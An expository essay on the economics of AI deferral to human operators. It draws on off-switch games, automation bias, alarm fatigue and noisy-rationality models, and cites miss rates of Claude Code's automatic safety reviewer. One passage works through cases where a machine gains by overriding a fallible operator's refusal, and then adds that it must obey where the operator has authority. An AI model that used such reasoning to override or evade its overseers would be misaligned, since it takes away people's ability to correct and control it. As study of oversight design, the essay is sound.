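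The 83% is uncertain because the test contained only 52 real dangerous actions, and sampling error alone puts the miss rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. According to Anthropic, in most of the misses it examined, the system detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* reports a much higher miss rate from an outside test that varied how clearly users stated their requests. Automatic mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. The gap suggests that an automated reviewer's error rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do.

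Automatic mode blocked 89.0% of the commands from the tester study, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it allowed. Having a person check every command as well would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. But those testers saw a stream of routine prompts. Someone who saw only a few doubtful requests a day might read them much more carefully, though the study did not test this.

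## Where the assumption of a rational operator fails

The paid testers who let most of the dangerous commands through do not fit the rational-actor assumption, under which the operator shares the system's goal and picks the best option given what they know. Many models of deferral make this assumption. The sensor-network study, for example, treats the software and the technician as a single player. The assumption implies that an uncertain machine never does worse by asking, if asking uses no time or other resources.

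### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action but does not know the action's value to a human, U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The paper is about when a robot would leave its off switch enabled, but a machine can use the same calculation to decide when to defer.

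A rational human who knows U approves the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring yields the larger of U and 0. The average from deferring is therefore at least as high as both the average from acting and the 0 from stopping. If U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Deferring to a rational human has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the human stops the action when U is −40.

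If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 9(1 − e) − 4e = 9 − 13e. This is less than the value of acting at once if e is above 4/13, or about 0.31. If the error rates differ, so that the human rejects a share v of good actions and approves a share a of bad ones, deferring is worth 9 − 9v − 4a.

| Operator | Good actions blocked | Bad actions allowed | Value of deferring |
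|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0% | 0% | 9 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 10% | 10% | 7.7 |
| Lenient | 0% | 90% | 5.4 |
| Strict | 40% | 0% | 5.4 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| Never answers, no fallback | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The lenient and strict operators are equally useful here, although the lenient one is right 91% of the time and the strict one only 64%. If an operator approves everything, asking is a net loss whenever it has any downside. If an operator never answers, the machine gives up an action worth 5. A designer therefore needs to know whether an operator tends to approve or reject wrongly, as well as how often the operator is wrong.

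The last two operators are examples of a general result. If the human approves with a probability p that does not depend on U, deferring is worth p times the average of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is never better than the best choice the machine could make alone.

### Overconfident machines and fallible humans

A machine that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler could not judge when to switch the car off.

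By the same logic, a machine that is too sure an action is safe may act alone when it should defer. Suppose the action in the example is harmful 10% of the time but the machine puts the risk at 1%. It would then defer only to an operator who errs less than about 4% of the time, when the correct threshold is 31%. With an operator who errs 10% of the time, it would act alone and get 5 on average, when deferring would have given 7.7. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) studies machines whose model of the human's goals may be wrong in this way. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine tries to serve a person's goals but has to infer them from what the person does.

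Making the machine less certain does not by itself solve the problem of an irrational operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty makes the machine more likely to defer, but that the machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the real uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead has the machine learn from rewards when to ask and when to act.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the human send the machine examples of their preferences, such as comparisons between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. Even with these examples, and with random errors in the human's choices, they find that the machine has a reason to leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. They also criticise an earlier version of the game for modelling an irrational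 human as someone who minimises utility. That person would block every good action in the example and allow every bad one, so deferring would be worth −4. This is a strange model of human error, because a machine that knew about it could do the opposite of each answer and get 9.

A machine can also treat the operator's answer as evidence instead of an order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. If the operator in the example errs 40% of the time, the action still has an 86% chance of being good after they say no. Obeying is worth 3.8, while acting regardless is worth 5.

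This advantage depends on knowing the error rate. If the operator errs only 10% of the time, obeying is worth 7.7, and a machine that overrides them loses 2.7. A machine that underestimates how rational the operator is can therefore override them when it would do better to obey. Where the operator has the right to decide, the machine has to obey at either error rate.

### A rational operator without the full picture

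Even a perfectly rational operator may give a poor answer if the machine has information they lack. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has file-deletion code that works on only one of two versions of the user's operating system. The user knows which version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely.

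| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 to them on average, and a user with version 2 should agree. The average result is (5 − 1) / 4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs version 1 code without asking, since this code does little harm on the wrong computer, and asks only about version 2 code. The average then rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

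If the assistant could tell the user which code it has, the user could decide every case correctly, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. They also show that sending only part of this information can make the best policy defer less often than it would with no message. Having better-informed users can also reduce deferral, because their answers may suit one kind of code better and another kind worse.

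*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. In its example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is giving way, so the grab has an expected value of −840, compared with +430 on a sound shelf. The operator cannot see the sensor data and puts the risk of a hazard at 30%. To her, the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would approve it. Asking would incur a penalty of 100 and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

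The operator's calculation leaves out what she could infer from the request. If the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she should treat a request as a warning and stop the grab. Tong calculates that a robot and operator who share this understanding gain an average of 96 over a robot that never asks, even though the robot is unsure of the operator's priorities.

A request is a weaker warning if the robot also asks about safe grabs. The operator should stop the grab if she thinks a hazard is at least 34% likely. If the robot asked about every dangerous grab and more than about 84% of safe ones, a request would no longer raise her estimate that far, and she would go back to approving. This problem is more severe with coding agents that ask before nearly every command.

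### Automation bias

Automation bias makes an operator more like the one who approves everything. If the operator accepts a share s of proposals without checking them and judges the rest perfectly, deferring in the example is worth 9 − 4s.

The paid testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If an operator approves bad actions at that rate, deferring is worth about 5.5, a gain of 0.54 over acting at once. With a rational operator, the gain would be 4. If the operator also rejected 3% of good actions, close to the share of prompts that users of the coding agent reject, the gain would fall from 0.54 to 0.27. A very small penalty for interrupting the operator would cancel that gain.

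In the experiment on robot routes, people judged a plan much more accurately when they also saw an alternative. This suggests that part of the problem is that people have nothing to compare a proposal with, which a designer can fix more easily than a person's general tendency to agree.

Accepting a proposal without checking it can also be a reasonable choice. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a check would prevent an average loss of 0.04 but take effort equivalent to a loss of 1. The operator shows a bias only if they keep accepting proposals without checking when a check would be worth the effort.

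*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also describes the reverse problem, in which people who trust a system too little, or their own judgement too much, override correct outputs. In the example, each extra percentage point of good actions rejected causes a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.04 for each extra point of bad actions approved.

### Alarms that people stop checking

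An operator who has seen many false alarms may stop responding to real ones, and a sensitive detector can easily cause this. In Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, the fast filter alone misses fewer dangerous actions than the filter and the slower check together, but it raises about 20 times as many false alarms.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and each flag goes to a person to examine. Only about one in 92 of the filter's flags would be real, compared with one in six from the two-stage system. If catching a dangerous action is worth 40 times the effort of examining a flag, a flag is worth examining only if its chance of being real is above one in 40. A rational operator would then ignore all the filter's flags and catch nothing. They would examine every flag from the two-stage system and catch up to 83% of the dangerous actions, so that system would be safer even though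 it is less sensitive.

A rational operator would also start responding again once the alarms improved, but only if they knew about the improvement. Even with the two-stage system, there is about a 15% chance that the first ten flags are all false. An operator who gives up then gets no further evidence that the flags are worth examining. A deferral system that stops consulting an expert has the same problem, since it collects no data that would show the expert had recovered.

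To find out whether operators ignore alarms out of habit or for good reason, a designer could reduce the false alarms, tell operators the new rate, and measure whether they respond more often. If they do not, a model that assumes they weigh the benefits and drawbacks of responding will overestimate how much reducing false alarms helps.

### Settling for a good-enough answer

People often accept an option and stop looking once its payoff exceeds some threshold, without knowing whether it is the best one available. Wang and Pinto trace this idea, known as satisficing, to Herbert Simon's 1947 work on administration.

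A system might offer an operator three repair plans, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 10. An operator who studies all three and picks the best gets 7.5 on average. One who studies them in turn and takes the first worth at least 6, or the best of the three if none reaches 6, averages 7.2 and studies only about two plans. If the effort of studying each plan takes 0.5 off the operator's gain, the second operator averages 6.3 and the first 6.0. Satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough, can therefore be the rational choice once the effort of searching counts.

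The English mammogram records show that spending less time per case does not always lead to more missed targets, but they do not show whether the readers were satisficing.

An operator who satisfices takes the first option that is good enough, so the order of the options matters. If the system puts its top-ranked option first, and that option is good enough, the operator will take it even if a better one comes later. The system therefore cannot treat the operator's choice as evidence that its top-ranked option was the best. It could vary the order to test this, but that would sometimes lead the operator to take a worse option.

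### Stress

Benavoli and colleagues note that people under time pressure may choose at random. The error formula that Bolton and colleagues use suggests how much this could matter. If e is set to the formula's probability of misinterpretation, deferring is worth 8.0 in neutral working conditions, 4.6 when harmful conditions outnumber helpful ones by three, and 1.6 when they outnumber them by four. Acting at once is worth 5, so the system should stop deferring when the margin reaches three.

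The formula covers working conditions in general and does not measure an operator's stress. The study of airport baggage screeners gives some experimental evidence that load has an effect, but a designer would also need to know which errors became more common.

The sensor-network study assumes that stress makes a technician less willing to do the job but no worse at it. This difference can change whether the machine should defer. If a stressed operator does not answer and the fallback is to act, the machine still gets 5, minus the penalty for waiting. If the operator answers at random, deferring is worth only 9 − 13 × 0.5 = 2.5. A button for declining requests could help by giving an overloaded operator an alternative to guessing.

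### Operators with aims of their own

An operator may reason well but pursue a goal that differs from the system's. Eskins and Sanders (2011), in *The multiple-asymmetric-utility system model*, make this point about computer security. They object to models that leave people out or give them fixed behaviour that does not depend on the system. In their approach, participants choose what is best by their own utilities, and their choices affect the security of the whole system.

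In the off-switch example, a careful check prevents an average loss of 4. Suppose the check takes time and effort that the operator values at 1. An operator who bore the whole loss would check every action. One who bears only a fifth of it gains 0.8 from checking, which is less than the value of the effort, so they approve everything unread. The organisation then loses an average of 4 because the operator avoided effort worth 1.

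This operator produces the same record as someone with severe automation bias, but different remedies work. Training to spot dangerous actions would not help, because the operator can already spot them. Reducing the effort of a check from 1 to 0.5 or raising the operator's share of the loss from a fifth to a third would each help. If better incentives do not change the catch rate, the cause is more likely to be inattention or lack of knowledge.

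Either explanation could account for the paid testers' behaviour, since they had nothing to lose from a destructive command and may have wanted to finish the session. To distinguish the two, researchers could pay some testers a bonus for each planted command they caught.

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight, which help to sort out these cases:

- causal power, meaning that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it;
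- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation and what to do;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

The operator who saves effort at the organisation's expense lacks only the right intentions. The warehouse operator has those but doesn't know about the bracket. Sterz and colleagues illustrate lost self-control with someone whose mind wanders because overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull. A person with a broken stop button lacks causal power, however alert and well-meaning they are.

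According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are together enough to make a person morally responsible. An operator can therefore be responsible for the outcome and still be an ineffective safeguard. The conditions help identify what to fix before measuring a probability for a deferral rule, but they do not supply that probability.

### Noisily rational choice

The most common replacement for a perfectly rational operator is one who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the probability of approving an action with value U is

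1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how noisy the choice is. At β = 0 the operator is perfectly rational, and as β grows the choice approaches a coin toss.

| β | Good actions rejected | Bad actions approved | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9 |
| 10 | 27% | 2% | 6.5 |
| 20 | 38% | 12% | 5.1 |
| 25 | 40% | 17% | 4.7 |

Deferring stops being worthwhile at a β of about 21. At that point the operator still catches most harmful actions but rejects so many good ones that the machine does better alone.

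Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring over the machine's best choice alone is

σ² × (average sensitivity of approval to U) − |μ| × (probability of being overruled).

Sensitivity is how much the chance of approval rises when U rises by one unit. The first term is large if the machine is uncertain and the human responds to the true value. The second is the machine's average loss if the human overrules it at random. Deferring is worthwhile when the first term is larger.

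If approving the dangerous commands had a negative value for the testers, the model puts the chance of approval below 50% for any β, but in the tester study they approved 86.4% of them. The model reproduces that figure only if approving had a positive value of about 1.85β. Either the testers gained something by approving or they did not realise what the commands would do, and the approvals alone do not show which.

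This is a general difficulty with inferring what people want from what they do. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) point out that human behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models, including perfect and noisy rationality. They work out mathematically how far behaviour can depart from each model before the conclusions about a person's preferences become wrong.

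Noisy choice is more plausible when an operator has to pick between similar options. It also suggests that offering fewer options would help. Suppose an operator chooses among ten categories, with β = 1 and a score for the right category that is 2 points higher than for each of the others. They pick the right one 45% of the time. If the machine narrows the list to three categories, and the right one is among them 95% of the time, the success rate rises to 75%. Sterz and colleagues describe a method of this kind, in which the machine decides alone if only one category remains and otherwise lets the person choose from the shortlist. They cite research in which accuracy on certain tasks was higher when people had to choose from the shortlist.

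### Models learned from behaviour

Another option is to learn what people do by observing them, without assuming that they choose well. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, start from an existing model of people walking along a virtual pavement, who have to follow the path, avoid obstacles and pick up litter. For each task, the model contains learned scores for turning left, going straight and turning right, which depend on the distance and angle to the nearest relevant object. The model weights each task by how much the walker cares about it.

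Junges and colleagues turn this into an MDP by adding up the weighted scores and converting them into probabilities with the softmax function. Each movement's probability is proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is called the temperature. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% at τ = 1, but 37%, 33% and 30% at τ = 10. With two options that score U and 0, softmax is the same formula as noisily rational choice, but here the scores come from data on behaviour, so they can include habits that do not serve the person's interests.

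Sometimes the model does not determine the probabilities, for example because two obstacles are equally close or because the data do not cover the situation. *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) leaves the choice open in such cases. The model checker then finds a plan for the robot that meets its requirement however that choice is made.

The same treatment would suit operator records that cover quiet periods but not busy ones. The model would use the recorded probabilities for quiet periods and allow any response in busy ones.

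Such models soon become large. In the 2016 study, describing human behaviour took more than 80,000 lines of code. A game between one human and one robot on an 8-by-8 grid had 16 million states and took more than 20 hours to build and three to analyse. The human it modelled was a pedestrian, not an operator who answers requests, so the study demonstrates a method but does not supply a model of how operators respond.

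*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to a deferral problem. Attackers may feed a drone false GPS data, so the drone sometimes asks its operator to compare the camera picture with a map and say whether the reported location is right. In experiments with 36 participants and 641 attempts, the error rate was 15.0% for people who compared road patterns, 19.3% for those who looked for landmarks and 20.4% for those who looked at terrain. The overall rate was about 17%. If e were 17% in the off-switch example, deferring would have a value of 6.8, so it would be worth asking these operators.

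To predict where an operator is likely to succeed, Elfar and colleagues trained a model on a separate survey in which people rated how similar 100 pairs of locations looked. If two pictures show the same place, the predicted chance of a correct answer is their predicted similarity. If they show different places, it is one minus that similarity. An operator comparing two different places with a predicted similarity of 0.8 would therefore be right only 20% of the time. A constant success rate would miss this weakness, which an attacker could exploit by diverting the drone to a place that looks like its intended location.

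The drone has no access to its true position, so its plan must not depend on that position. Elfar and colleagues' model therefore works through several of the drone's moves first and fills in the attacker's moves only when the operator checks the drone's location. The resulting plan sets the drone's route and when it requests a location check, within a limit on workload.

The human part of the model leaves out the operator's skill and current workload, and assumes that repeating a task does not change the chance of success. With a 17% error rate, three independent attempts would all fail only 0.5% of the time. But if the operator fails because the landscape has no distinctive features, a second and third look at the same place will probably fail too. The survey also measured impressions of similarity, not success at the task, so a fair test would compare the predictions with new attempts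 by operators.

### What the rational model is still good for

The rational model gives an upper limit on the benefit of asking. In the off-switch example, a perfect operator who knows U adds only 4, so a system should never ask if the drawbacks of a request outweigh that gain. A designer can calculate this limit without data on people. The gap between the limit and an operator's measured performance is the amount that training, information or better incentives could recover. For the testers' approval rate, the gap is 4 − 0.54 = 3.46 per request, which is most of the possible benefit.

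The model also needs no data on past behaviour, which is useful for a new system. Its predictions are most likely to hold when the operator understands the options, has time to compare them and bears the consequences. Benavoli and colleagues' version with random errors is a better choice when two options are close in value and people have trouble telling them apart.

To choose between the models for an existing system, a designer can change the stakes and compare the results with each model's predictions. For example, the designer could double both the gain from a good action and the loss from a bad one.

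| Model of the operator | Predicted effect on approvals of bad actions |
|---|---|
| Rational | None, as there are no such approvals |
| Noisily rational, β = 20 | Fall from 12% to 2% |
| Pursuing their own aims | Fall only if the operator bears enough of the loss |
| Approving by habit | None |
| Learned from past records | Unknown, unless the records cover different stakes |

If bad approvals fall sharply, that supports the noisily rational model. If they fall only when the operator's pay depends on the result, a model in which the operator has separate aims should predict better. If neither change makes a difference, a fixed approval rate may be the best description, and the off-switch result implies that asking this operator has no value.

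Models learned from behaviour do better than models that assume a rational operator when the same kind of request recurs under similar conditions and there are plenty of records. They are least reliable just after a change to the deferral rule, because the new rule sends people different requests. If a system used to ask about every action and now asks only about the riskiest, the designer cannot assume the old approval rate still holds and has to collect new answers under the new rule.
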